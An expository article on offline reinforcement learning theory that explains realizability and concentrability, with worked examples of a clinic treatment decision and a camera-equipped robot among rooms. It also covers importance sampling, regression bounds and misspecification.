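# Realizability and concentrability in offline reinforcement learning

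## Learning a policy from logged data: the setting and the goal

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. In online reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and observes what follows. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed set of logged transitions, with no further interaction.

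Researchers accept this handicap mostly for practical reasons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points to clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately. An online learner would have to experiment on real patients or students, and its early experiments would often be bad. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes offline evaluation, which estimates a given policy's expected return, from offline learning, which looks for a good policy. A trader who learns a strategy from past data and backtests it before using it does both.

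Much of the theory assumes realizability and concentrability. Realizability means that the class of functions the learner chooses from contains the optimal value function. Concentrability means that the data cover every state-action pair a policy can reach. Stating either condition precisely requires a model that defines "value" and "reach".

### The decision process

That model is the discounted Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward function R(s,a) with values between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a distribution d_0 over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for each action. Running π produces a trajectory s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, … and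 the policy's return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

If rewards are at most 1, no return exceeds 1/(1−γ). This number is also a rough horizon in time steps, because discounting makes rewards much further ahead add little to the return.

In a simple example, a patient is either ill or well, and at each step a clinic chooses to treat or wait. The patient starts out ill. Treatment cures an ill patient with probability 1/3 and otherwise changes nothing. Waiting never changes the patient's state, and a well patient stays well under either action. The reward is 1 for each step in the well state and 0 for each step in the ill state, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

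The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and then following π. Q* is the same quantity for an optimal policy, and a policy that picks the action with the largest Q* in every state is optimal. In the clinic, permanent health has a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best policy always treats an ill patient, and its value v from the ill state solves v = 0.9 × (1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × v), which gives v = 7.5.

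| State and action | Reward | Next state | Q^π if π always waits | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill, treat | 0 | well with probability 1/3, else ill | 3 | 7.5 |
| ill, wait | 0 | ill | 0 | 6.75 |
| well, either | 1 | well | 10 | 10 |

The same treatment has a value of 3 in one column and 7.5 in the other because a policy that always waits would never follow up a failed attempt.

Both Q-functions satisfy a consistency equation, which the two Bellman operators express. For any function f of states and actions,

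(T^π f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ f(s',π) ]

(T f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ max_a' f(s',a') ]

where s' follows P(·|s,a) and f(s',π) is the average of f(s',a') over the actions π would take. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged, and Q* the only one that T leaves unchanged. Repeated application of T leads to Q* from any starting point, because each application cuts the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ. From f = 0 the value of "well" in the clinic runs 0, 1, 1.9 and so on up to 10, while "ill, treat" runs 0, 0, 0.3 and climbs to 7.5.

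An offline learner cannot do this calculation because it does not know P. It can only estimate from data how far a candidate f is from consistency. The difference f − Tf is the Bellman error, and only Q* has zero Bellman error at every state-action pair. A function with zero error on only some pairs can be far from Q*. In the clinic, f = 0 has a Bellman error of zero on both ill pairs and −1 on the well pairs. If every logged transition starts from an ill patient, f = 0 fits the log perfectly, but its value for treatment is still off by 7.5.

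So it matters where policies go and where the data lie. The occupancy of a policy records the first:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Under constant treatment the patient is still ill at step t with probability (2/3)^t, so the pair (ill, treat) has occupancy 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.25, and the well state has the remaining 0.75. The return is the average reward under the occupancy divided by 1−γ, which here is 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, as before. The definitions here are from *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021), which also uses the distribution at a single time step. A distribution over state-action pairs is admissible if some policy, possibly random and changing over time, produces it at some step. In the clinic, a distribution with all its weight on "well" is not admissible, because some chance of illness remains after any finite number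 of treatments.

### Tuples and trajectories

Theorists work with two forms of data. In the first, the log consists of independent tuples (s,a,r,s'), where (s,a) is drawn from a data distribution μ, the reward is r = R(s,a), and s' follows P(·|s,a). In the second, someone runs a logging policy and records complete trajectories. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, calls the first form oracle-generated. The name fits because μ may put weight on states that no policy would reach. A clinic's records take the second form, but most theorems assume the first, and Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) still use it as their basic setting in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*.

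One reason to assume independent tuples is that it simplifies proofs. Tuples cut from the same trajectory depend on one another, and a proof would otherwise have to track that dependence. Jiang and Xie explain that independence is a standard simplification that avoids this. Describing the data by a distribution μ is also more general, since μ can describe a log pooled from many sources that no single policy generated.

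Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that logged trajectories can be split into tuples but cannot be rebuilt from them. A method that needs only tuples therefore also works on trajectories, with some care about the dependence between tuples from the same trajectory. An impossibility proof for tuples does not carry over to trajectories, because whole trajectories give the learner more information. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) shows that when value functions are linear in known features, trajectories suffice for statistically efficient learning, although tuples provably do not.

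The tuple model also assumes that the data reach the relevant states, which can require a very large number of episodes. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied the case where someone must fix the logging policy in advance, without knowing the environment. Even the best choice needs on the order of A^min(S−1,H)/ε² episodes in the worst case, where A and S are the numbers of actions and states, H is the episode length and ε is the permitted loss. With 2 actions, 21 states and 20 steps, the numerator is already 2^20. If the learner could instead sample state-action pairs uniformly, a polynomial number of samples would be enough. Bounds stated in terms of μ describe how much a learner can do with good coverage, but not how hard that coverage is to obtain.

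Real logs often contain less information than the data in either model. They may record only whether a proof passed or a patient recovered, with no reward for the individual steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes the case where the single label is an unbiased estimate of the total reward. Under realizability and completeness assumptions, and with good coverage of the best policy, order H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough, and no method can do better up to logarithmic factors. This is a factor of H more than with rewards at every step. If the goal itself is all-or-nothing, so that a trajectory counts only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and constant concentrability.

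### Why the number of states must not appear

For problems with few states, theorists have largely settled how much data offline learning needs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that no algorithm can guarantee a loss of at most ε from fewer than order |S|·C*/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, where C* measures how well the data cover an optimal policy. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that planning in a model estimated from the log matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

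A guarantee that requires a sample size proportional to the number of states is useful for a gridworld with a hundred cells. But if the state is an image of 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels, there are 2^784 possible states, or about 10^236. If the state is a text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470. No dataset could be that large, so the guarantee is useless for these problems.

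The dependence on |S| comes from having to learn about each state separately. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a process that differ only in the reward at one state, which is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. The learner can tell them apart only if the log contains that state. When the state space is very large, most states never appear in the log, and almost all of those that do appear exactly once, so the learner can't average over repeated observations. It has to use data from some states to learn about others.

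The learner chooses a value function from a function class F, a set of candidates such as all linear functions of some features or all the functions a neural network can represent as its weights vary. The amount of data needed to choose well within F depends on the size of F, which is naturally measured by log|F| when F is finite. Infinite classes need other measures, such as roughly d for linear functions of d features.

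This leads to the standard definition of success. A learned policy π̂ is ε-optimal if

J(π*) − E[ J(π̂) ] ≤ ε

where π* is an optimal policy and the expectation runs over the random draw of the data and any randomness in the algorithm. (Some authors ask for the inequality with probability at least 1−δ instead.) An algorithm is sample-efficient if it finds an ε-optimal policy from a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1−γ), C and log|F|, with no dependence on |S|. C is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that an admissible distribution gives to a state-action pair and the probability that μ gives it.

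### What supervised learning has and offline learning lacks

Supervised learning easily achieves guarantees that depend on the class size only through its logarithm. For a fixed classifier and n held-out labelled images, the share of mistakes is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such an average strays from its mean, puts this share within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error rate with probability at least 1−δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. Dividing δ by a million makes the estimate hold for a million classifiers at once, and the margin grows only to 3.0 points. For a class F, the margin therefore depends on log|F| but does not depend on the number of possible images.

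In offline reinforcement learning, averaging the returns of held-out trajectories estimates the logging policy's return. This average does not estimate the candidate policy's return, because the candidate would have taken different actions and reached different states.

Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by reweighting. Suppose trajectories end after H steps and the logging policy is π_D. The probability of a trajectory under any policy is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for both policies. In the ratio they cancel, so the learner can compute the weight

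w(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_D(a_t|s_t)

without knowing anything about the environment. The average of w(τ) times the logged return is an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided π_D sometimes takes every action that π might take. It needs no function class and no Markov property. With it one could copy the supervised recipe exactly: estimate every candidate's return, pick the best, and check it on held-out data.

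A trajectory's importance weight is the product of H one-step ratios π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), so if C_A bounds each ratio, the weight can be as large as (C_A)^H. Since its mean is 1, its mean square is also at most (C_A)^H. Jiang and Xie derive from this that order (C_A)^H·V_max²·log(1/δ)/ε² trajectories suffice to estimate one policy's return to within ε, where V_max is the largest possible return. If C_A is 1 + 1/H, the exponential factor stays below 2.72, but then the candidate hardly differs from the logging policy. When H = 1, the factor is only C_A, and companies do use importance sampling for one-step decisions.

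Their example of how importance sampling goes wrong has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the candidate policy always takes the first. Over 20 steps, a logged trajectory matches the candidate with probability 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A matching trajectory has weight 2^20, and any other has weight zero. With 10,000 trajectories, the importance sampling estimate is zero about 99% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, a single trajectory matches, and the estimate is about 105 times its return.

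Yet this problem is easy. The same log contains 200,000 transitions, about half of them with the first action. Even if the rewards were noisy, their average over those transitions would estimate that action's mean reward to within about 0.004 with 95% confidence, and the 20-step return to within about 0.09. Importance sampling does not use the fact that all the exponentially many action sequences pass through the same state.

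Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named the problem and showed that it can also arise with multiple states. In their example, the states form a circle. The logging policy steps clockwise with some fixed probability, and the candidate steps counterclockwise with the same probability. Trajectory weights again have exponentially large variance, but by symmetry both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so a one-step ratio is the only correction needed. They propose weighting by how often each policy visits a state-action pair instead of how likely each is to produce the whole trajectory.

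Weighting by visits does not always reduce variance. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) constructed a two-step process in which it has a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.23 for plain trajectory weighting. But they also proved that, under mild regularity conditions, the variance of trajectory weighting grows at least exponentially with the horizon H whenever the two policies differ, while the variance of weighting by visits is at most of order H² if the visit ratios are bounded and the learner knows them.

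The same product causes problems in training language models, where each token is an action and the horizon is the length of the response. *VESPO* (2026), a method for learning from responses that an earlier checkpoint wrote, starts from the exponential variance of the sequence weight. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the ratio for a single token has low variance but is biased, because it ignores how likely each policy was to write the preceding text, while the full product is unbiased but has much higher variance.

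In the one-state example, the candidate's occupancy of the first action is 1 and the log's share of it is 1/2. Their ratio is 2 at any horizon, whereas the trajectory weight was 2^20. State-based methods aim for this reduction, but they give up the held-out test to get it. In a large state space, the learner can't compute visit ratios or Q-functions directly from the log. It has to estimate them within a function class, so its guarantee depends on the assumptions about that class.

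## Realizability: the function class contains the optimal value function

Realizability, Q* ∈ F, is the weakest assumption theorists usually make about the function class. It requires some member of F to equal Q* at every state-action pair, including pairs that never appear in the log, but the learner does not know which member this is. In the clinic example, F must contain the function with value 7.5 for treating an ill patient, 6.75 for waiting and 10 for a well patient.

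### Weaker and stronger variants

Evaluating a policy π requires Q^π ∈ F instead. Ordinary realizability is the special case π = π*, since Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. For other policies, neither condition implies the other. For example, a class containing only the Q-function of constant waiting (3, 0 and 10) satisfies the condition for evaluating that policy but does not contain Q*, while a class containing only Q* does not contain the Q-function of constant waiting.

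All-policy realizability is stronger than both, because F must contain Q^π for every π. In the clinic, a policy that treats ill patients with probability p has value v = 30p/(1+3p) from the ill state. Its Q-function is 3 + 0.6v for treating, 0.9v for waiting and 10 for a well patient. As p goes from 0 to 1, v goes from 0 to 7.5, so F must contain infinitely many functions. These functions all lie on one line, so a linear class with two features contains them. Che uses this linear form, in which every policy π has its own parameter vector θ^π and Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ^π for known features φ.

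A still stronger assumption is that the learner has a finite class of models, one of which has the true transition probabilities and rewards. The learner can compute each model's optimal Q-function without data, and these Q-functions form a realizable value class no larger than the model class. For example, if the clinic knows that the cure probability is 1/9, 1/3 or 1, then the value of treating an ill patient must be 5, 7.5 or 9. The same construction gives a realizable class for evaluating any fixed policy. Linear MDPs also assume structure in the transitions and rewards, but without listing candidate models. They assume that P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s') for known φ and unknown ψ, and that rewards are linear in φ. The expected value of the next state is then linear in φ for every policy, so every Q^π is too.

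Different models can have the same Q*. For example, a clinic where treatment never cures anyone but earns a reward of 0.75 each time has the same Q* as the original clinic. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a realizable model class allows learning from polynomially many samples with no other condition on the class. They conjectured that this is not true of a realizable value class.

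### The regression bound behind the assumption

Realizability comes from regression, where the data are pairs (x,y) with x drawn from μ, and the target f*(x) is the mean of y given x. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call a regression problem realizable, or well-specified, if f* ∈ F. In a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step, Q*(s,a) is the mean reward of action a in state s, so Q* is realizable exactly when the regression of reward on (s,a) is well-specified.

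With no restriction on f*, a learner needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible inputs. With f* ∈ F, least squares does far better. Let f̂ be the member of F with the smallest average of (f(x) − y)² over n examples, and suppose that labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1−δ,

E_μ[ (f̂(x) − f*(x))² ] ≤ 11 · log(|F|/δ) / n

Textbooks usually state only the order of the bound, log(|F|/δ)/n, but the constant is easy to derive. For a fixed f, consider the squared error of f on each example minus that of f*. This difference has mean m = E_μ[(f − f*)²], because the noise in y averages out, and variance at most 4m. Let L = log(|F|/δ). Bernstein's inequality, which is like Hoeffding's but accounts for the variance, shows that for all f in F at once, the average difference in the data is at most √(8mL/n) + 4L/(3n) below m. The last step uses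 realizability. Because f* is in F, the average squared error of f̂ is no larger than that of f*, so the average difference for f̂ is at most zero. Hence m ≤ √(8mL/n) + 4L/(3n) for f̂, and solving for m gives the bound.

For a million functions, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0018, or a root-mean-square error of 0.043. It makes no difference whether x ranges over a hundred grid cells or 2^784 images. (Q-values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), which multiplies the root-mean-square error by the same factor.)

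For infinite classes, the logarithm of a covering number replaces log|F|. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of F is within α of one of them at every input. For linear functions of d features, with feature and parameter vectors of length at most 1, it is at most (1 + 2/α)^d, so bounds for linear classes contain d in place of log|F|. With d = 20 and α = 0.01, the logarithm of (1 + 2/α)^d is about 106, compared with 14 for a finite class of a million functions.

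Realizability is also monotone, meaning that adding functions to F never breaks it. Going from 10^6 to 10^12 functions in the example above raises the error only from 0.043 to 0.058. Anyone who doubts that F contains the target can therefore switch to a richer class with only modestly more data. Chen and Jiang point out that Bellman completeness lacks this property, since adding a single function can break it.

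### No label for Q*

The regression bound does not transfer directly to offline reinforcement learning, because the log contains no labels for Q*. If the log consists of complete trajectories, the return that follows a pair (s,a) is an unbiased label for the logging policy's Q-function, which is usually not Q*. The target r + γ max_a' Q*(s',a') would be an unbiased label for Q*(s,a), but computing it requires knowing Q*.

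If the learner replaces Q* with a candidate f when computing the label, the label's mean is Tf, and the regression is well-specified only if Tf ∈ F. Realizability does not guarantee this, because it requires only that F contain Q*. Fitted iteration can therefore diverge even with infinite data and a realizable class.

Another approach is to choose the f with the smallest mean squared difference from the label it produces itself. Chen and Jiang show that this quantity equals the mean squared Bellman error plus γ² times the average variance of max_a' f(s',a'). The variance term is a problem because it penalises functions whose value differs between the possible next states, and Q* may well be one of them.

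The clinic example shows this effect. Let F contain only Q* and the constant function 5, and let the log contain all four state-action pairs equally often. For treating an ill patient, the label that Q* produces is 9 with probability 1/3 and 6.75 otherwise. Its mean is 7.5, which matches Q*, but its variance is 1.125. The other three pairs add no error, so the average squared error of Q* is 1.125/4, or about 0.28. The constant function misses its own label by 0.5 on every pair, so its average squared error is 0.25. Even with unlimited data, the learner picks the constant function, which rates treating and waiting as equally good.

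In a simulator, the learner can draw two independent next states from the same state-action pair and use them to remove the variance term. Chen and Jiang note that some algorithms then succeed with realizability as the only condition on the function class. A logged dataset from a large state space almost never contains a second draw from the same pair.

### When F only comes close to Q*

An obvious objection is that no real class contains Q* exactly. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, accept it: they write that realizability rarely holds in practice and that nobody knows by how much it fails. The usual relaxation measures the distance from Q* to F in the maximum norm:

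ε_F = min_{f∈F} max_{s,a} | f(s,a) − Q*(s,a) |

Acting greedily on the closest f lowers the return by at most 2ε_F/(1−γ), and often doesn't lower it at all. In the clinic example, treating beats waiting by 0.75, so the greedy action is still correct for any f within 0.37 of Q*.

Definitions of ε_F vary. Chen and Jiang define it as the smallest mean squared Bellman error under μ that any function in F achieves. A function within ε of Q* everywhere has a Bellman error of at most (1+γ)ε, so closeness to Q* in the maximum norm implies a small mean squared Bellman error. The converse is false. In the earlier example with a log of ill patients, the zero function had a small error under μ but was not close to Q* in the maximum norm.

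Finding a function nearly as good as the best one in the class is harder. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári define the approximation factor as the learner's error divided by the error of the best function in the class. In linear regression, if the error is averaged over the distribution that generated the data, the factor approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, so the learner eventually does about as well as the best function in the class.

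The factor grows once the learner has to predict under another distribution. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with a class of two functions. Put numbers on their construction: one function is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The other is exact on 96% of the data and off by just under 0.5 on the remaining 4%, so its mean squared error is slightly below 0.01. Least squares chooses the second. If the test distribution lies entirely within that 4%, the mean squared error is about 0.25, which is 25 times that of the rejected function. In general, if C bounds the density ratio between test and training distributions and ε is the maximum-norm error of the best function, least squares has a test error of order

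C·ε² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n

and more data shrinks only the second term. In offline reinforcement learning the test distribution is wherever the learned policy goes, so this situation is the normal one.

Estimating a value function adds difficulties because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári studied a fixed policy with linear features and infinite data, so that only approximation error remained. In their simplest bad case, the data contain one state, which leads to a second state whose reward does not appear in the data. The class can represent the first state's value exactly, but the data don't determine that value, so the approximation factor is infinite. If the data include every state but the learner sees states only through their features, the best achievable factor in the maximum norm is 2/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9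 and 200 for γ = 0.99. A learner that can tell all the states apart achieves a factor of 1, but it must learn about each state separately, so the sample size it needs grows with |S|.

Some of the amplification comes from least squares rather than from the problem itself. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy propose a method that compares two candidates only at points where their predictions differ by at least 3ε, then selects the candidate whose worst comparison is best. In the two-function example, the predictions differ by only 0.1 on 96% of the data, so the method ignores those points. It selects the first function, which is clearly better on the other 4%. The test error is then at most 17ε² plus the same statistical term as before, so C no longer multiplies ε².

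In offline reinforcement learning, this method reduces the loss due to misspecification from order ε√C/(1−γ) to order ε/(1−γ). The result requires concentrability, as well as realizability and completeness to within ε in the maximum norm. If the class is close to its target only on average under μ, no method that outputs a member of the class can avoid amplifying the misspecification error, which is a good reason to prefer the maximum norm. The method also seems computationally intractable, so for now the result mainly shows what is statistically achievable.

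*Infinitesimal Operator World Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of error for offline learning in continuous time. Its bound has one term for the error in estimating the dynamics from limited data and another for the distance between a kernel-based class and the true optimal value function.

### Learning without realizability

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) drops the assumption altogether. It studies learners that have only a class Π of policies and try to match the best policy in it, whether or not that policy is optimal. Taking the greedy policy of each function in a realizable value class gives a policy class that contains an optimal policy and is no larger. The converse fails, and policies can be much simpler than value functions. In the clinic example, treating the ill is optimal for every positive cure probability, but Q* changes with the exact probability.

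In classification, the number of examples needed for agnostic learning from a finite class grows only with the logarithm of the class size. Li reports that reinforcement learning with some policy classes needs on the order of min(A^H, |Π|, |S|A)/ε² samples, even when the learner can query a simulator at any state-action pair. With 2 actions, 20 steps, a million policies and a huge state space, the numerator is a million, whereas log|Π| is about 14.

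Some policy classes need fewer samples. Li proves that with a simulator, the worst-case sample size depends on the spanning capacity of Π, the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step of any deterministic process. In one-step problems, the spanning capacity is at most A. With two actions and policies that depart from a default action in only one state, it is H + 1, regardless of the number of states.

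Li also considers a learner that can start episodes from an exploratory distribution μ and act from there. Even if μ has good coverage in the sense of pushforward concentrability, which bounds P(s'|s,a)/μ(s') for every transition, no algorithm can match the best policy in Π for every policy class Π using a number of samples polynomial in that bound. The impossibility also applies to offline learners, because a learner with access to μ could generate an offline dataset itself. Li leaves the question open when plain concentrability holds and the policy class contains an optimal policy.

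Positive results therefore rely on structure in the policy class. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, assume that Π is convex and satisfies a gradient-dominance condition, which means roughly that if no small change within Π improves a policy much, that policy is close to the best in Π. They prove sample bounds for three policy-learning algorithms under this condition. It is strictly weaker than the usual completeness and coverage assumptions and does not require Π to contain an optimal policy.

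## Concentrability: the data cover every state-action pair a policy can reach

Realizability is a condition on the function class. Concentrability is a condition on the data distribution μ and also, less obviously, on the environment. In the form that Chen and Jiang use, the concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number for which

ν(s,a) ≤ C · μ(s,a)

holds for every admissible distribution ν and every state-action pair. Summing both sides over all pairs shows that C is at least 1. If μ gives no weight to some pair that a policy can reach, C is infinite.

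Suppose the clinic's log contains the four state-action pairs equally often. Some policy treats an ill patient at the first step with probability 1, and μ gives that pair probability 1/4, so the ratio is 4. No probability exceeds 1, so no ratio exceeds 4, and C = 4. If the log records only constant treatment, it never contains the pair (ill, wait), and C is infinite, even though constant treatment is the best policy. The weaker condition of single-policy concentrability still holds for this log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, uses the name "concentrability coefficient" for the optimal policy's ratio alone.

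The definition covers all policies because the learner's final policy depends on the data, so we can't know in advance which state-action pairs it will reach. It includes policies that change over time because proofs often compare the learned policy with one that follows it for a few steps and then switches to an optimal policy. The occupancy d^π is also at most Cμ, because it is a weighted average of the distributions that π produces at single steps.

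### The change-of-measure lemma

Regression controls an error on average over μ, while a policy's loss depends on the error where the policy goes. Concentrability connects the two. Let g be any function of states and actions, for instance the difference between an estimate and Q*. For every admissible ν,

E_ν[g²] = Σ ν(s,a) g(s,a)² ≤ Σ C μ(s,a) g(s,a)² = C · E_μ[g²]

where the sums run over all state-action pairs. This is the whole proof. The inequality replaces ν(s,a) by the larger number Cμ(s,a) in each term, which is valid because squares are never negative. The mean squared error thus grows by at most a factor C, and the root-mean-square error by at most √C.

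The factor can't be improved in general. In the clinic with the uniform log, an estimate could be off by 1 for treating an ill patient and exact everywhere else. Its mean squared error would then be 1/4 under μ but 1 at the first step of a policy that treats.

Squaring the error also matters because it stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. If g is +1 on half of the data and −1 on the other half, its average under μ is zero, but a policy that visits only the first half has an average error of 1. A small signed average error under μ therefore doesn't bound the average error under other distributions, even when C is small.

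### One-step problems need no further condition

In a contextual bandit, the lemma and the regression bound together give a complete guarantee. A context s comes from d_0, the learner picks an action a, and a reward between 0 and 1 with mean Q*(s,a) ends the episode. Let f̂ be the least-squares fit to the logged rewards within a realizable class F, and let π̂ choose the action with the largest f̂(s,a). The loss of π̂ is

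J(π*) − J(π̂) = E[ Q*(s,π*) − Q*(s,π̂) ]

≤ E[ Q*(s,π*) − f̂(s,π*) ] + E[ f̂(s,π̂) − Q*(s,π̂) ]

where s follows d_0. The second line adds f̂(s,π̂) − f̂(s,π*), which is never negative because π̂ maximises f̂. Each expectation is an average error of f̂ under an admissible distribution, that of π* or that of π̂. An average error is at most the root-mean-square error, and by the lemma this is at most √C times the root-mean-square error under μ. With the regression bound 11·log(|F|/δ)/n from above,

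J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 √( 11 · C · log(|F|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1−δ. To get a loss of at most ε, it is enough to have

n ≥ 44 · C · log(|F|/δ) / ε²

If the logged contexts also come from d_0, C is the largest value of 1/π_D(a|s), where π_D is the logging policy. If that policy chooses uniformly among four actions, C = 4. For a million functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, about 296,000 logged decisions then suffice, regardless of the number of possible contexts. If the logging policy instead takes one of the actions only 1% of the time, C rises to 100 and the number of decisions that suffices rises to about 7.4 million.

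Realizability and concentrability are therefore enough for one-step problems. With several steps, the change-of-measure lemma still holds at every step, but the log has no labels for Q*, so we need something other than the regression bound to guarantee that the error under μ is small.

### What earlier versions of the coefficient bound

The coefficient came out of work on multi-step problems. Earlier analyses of approximate dynamic programming bounded a policy's loss by the largest error over all states, which regression does not control. On N equally likely states, a function with a root-mean-square error of e can be off by e√N at one state. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, derived bounds from mean squared errors instead.

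Munos introduced C(μ), the largest value of P(s'|s,a)/μ(s') over all transitions, which later papers call pushforward concentrability. It is small when transitions are noisy. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, μ is uniform, and every action spreads the next state evenly over an interval of length 0.1. The next state has density 10 on that interval, so C(μ) = 10 even though there are infinitely many states. If the transitions were deterministic, C(μ) would be infinite. With N states and uniform μ, a single deterministic transition makes C(μ) equal to N.

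Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, replaced the single transition by the distribution after m steps. Starting from a distribution ρ, let

c(m) = max Pr(s_m = s) / μ(s)

where the maximum runs over all states s and all sequences of m policies. The coefficient in the main bound is a weighted average of these numbers,

C_{ρ,μ} = (1−γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m)

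and it is never larger than C(μ). It can be far smaller. If every policy merely permutes N states, a uniform start remains uniform forever, so c(m) = 1 for every m and the average is 1, while C(μ) = N. Munos also considers a chain of N states on which each action moves one step in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. The ends of the chain are absorbing, so C(μ) is again N for uniform μ. But probability can pile up at an end only gradually, and c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. For γ = 0.9 the weighted average is then at most 18.1, however long the chain. If some policy sends all states to the same place in one step, the average does reach N.

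Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, used both coefficients to prove finite-sample bounds for continuous state spaces. They call c(m) the m-step concentrability and its weighted average the discounted-average concentrability. They note that the single-transition condition excludes deterministic and partly deterministic systems, which may matter in finance, for example. The averaged condition admits many of them. It allows c(m) to grow with m, even exponentially, as long as it grows more slowly than (1/γ)^m. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos used the same average in 2008 to bound the loss of approximate policy iteration in terms of the Bellman errors of the estimated Q-functions.

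All of these versions use the largest ratio over states. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced it by a root-mean-square ratio. The reason this works is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

E_ν[ |g| ] = E_μ[ (ν/μ)·|g| ] ≤ √( E_μ[ (ν/μ)² ] ) · √( E_μ[ g² ] )

The first factor on the right is at most √C, and it can be much smaller when policies seldom reach the poorly covered states. Suppose no policy reaches a rare complication with probability above 1%, the complication makes up 0.01% of the log, and the ratio is at most 2 everywhere else. The largest ratio is 100, so √C multiplies the root-mean-square error by 10. The mean square of the ratio is at most 0.01 × 100 + 2 = 3, so the first factor is at most √3 ≈ 1.73.

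Their example is a chain of N states on which the policy drifts to one end. With uniform μ, the largest ratio tends to N and the root-mean-square ratio to √N. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the change-of-measure lemma multiplies the error by √C, which also equals √N on that chain.

Chen and Jiang return to the largest ratio and drop the discounting. They require one constant C to bound the ratio for every state-action pair at every step. The weights in the discounted average sum to 1, so if C bounds every c(m), it also bounds the average. Their condition is therefore stronger than the averaged one, and it rules out a c(m) that grows without limit. They accept the stronger condition for simplicity, because they consider the refinements largely separate from the questions they study.

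### Small coefficients with very many states

Many environments with a huge number of states have a C much smaller than N, the number of state-action pairs, for a suitable data distribution μ. A uniform μ guarantees only C ≤ N, and C would be of little use if it always grew with the number of states.

Suppose a robot moves among ten rooms and has four actions. It doesn't observe the room directly. Its camera delivers an image, drawn afresh at each step from a distribution q(·|z) over the billion images that room z can produce. No image belongs to two rooms, so there are ten billion states. Let μ choose a room uniformly, then an image from that room's distribution, then an action uniformly. If s is an image from room z,

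ν(s,a) / μ(s,a) = ν(z) · q(s|z) · ν(a|s) / ( 1/10 · q(s|z) · 1/4 ) = 40 · ν(z) · ν(a|s) ≤ 40

The factor q(s|z) cancels because no policy can influence which image a room produces. So C ≤ 40 no matter how many images each room can produce, and the learner does not need to know that the rooms exist.

Although μ satisfies the bound of 40, a log of a million transitions still lacks nearly all of the ten billion images.

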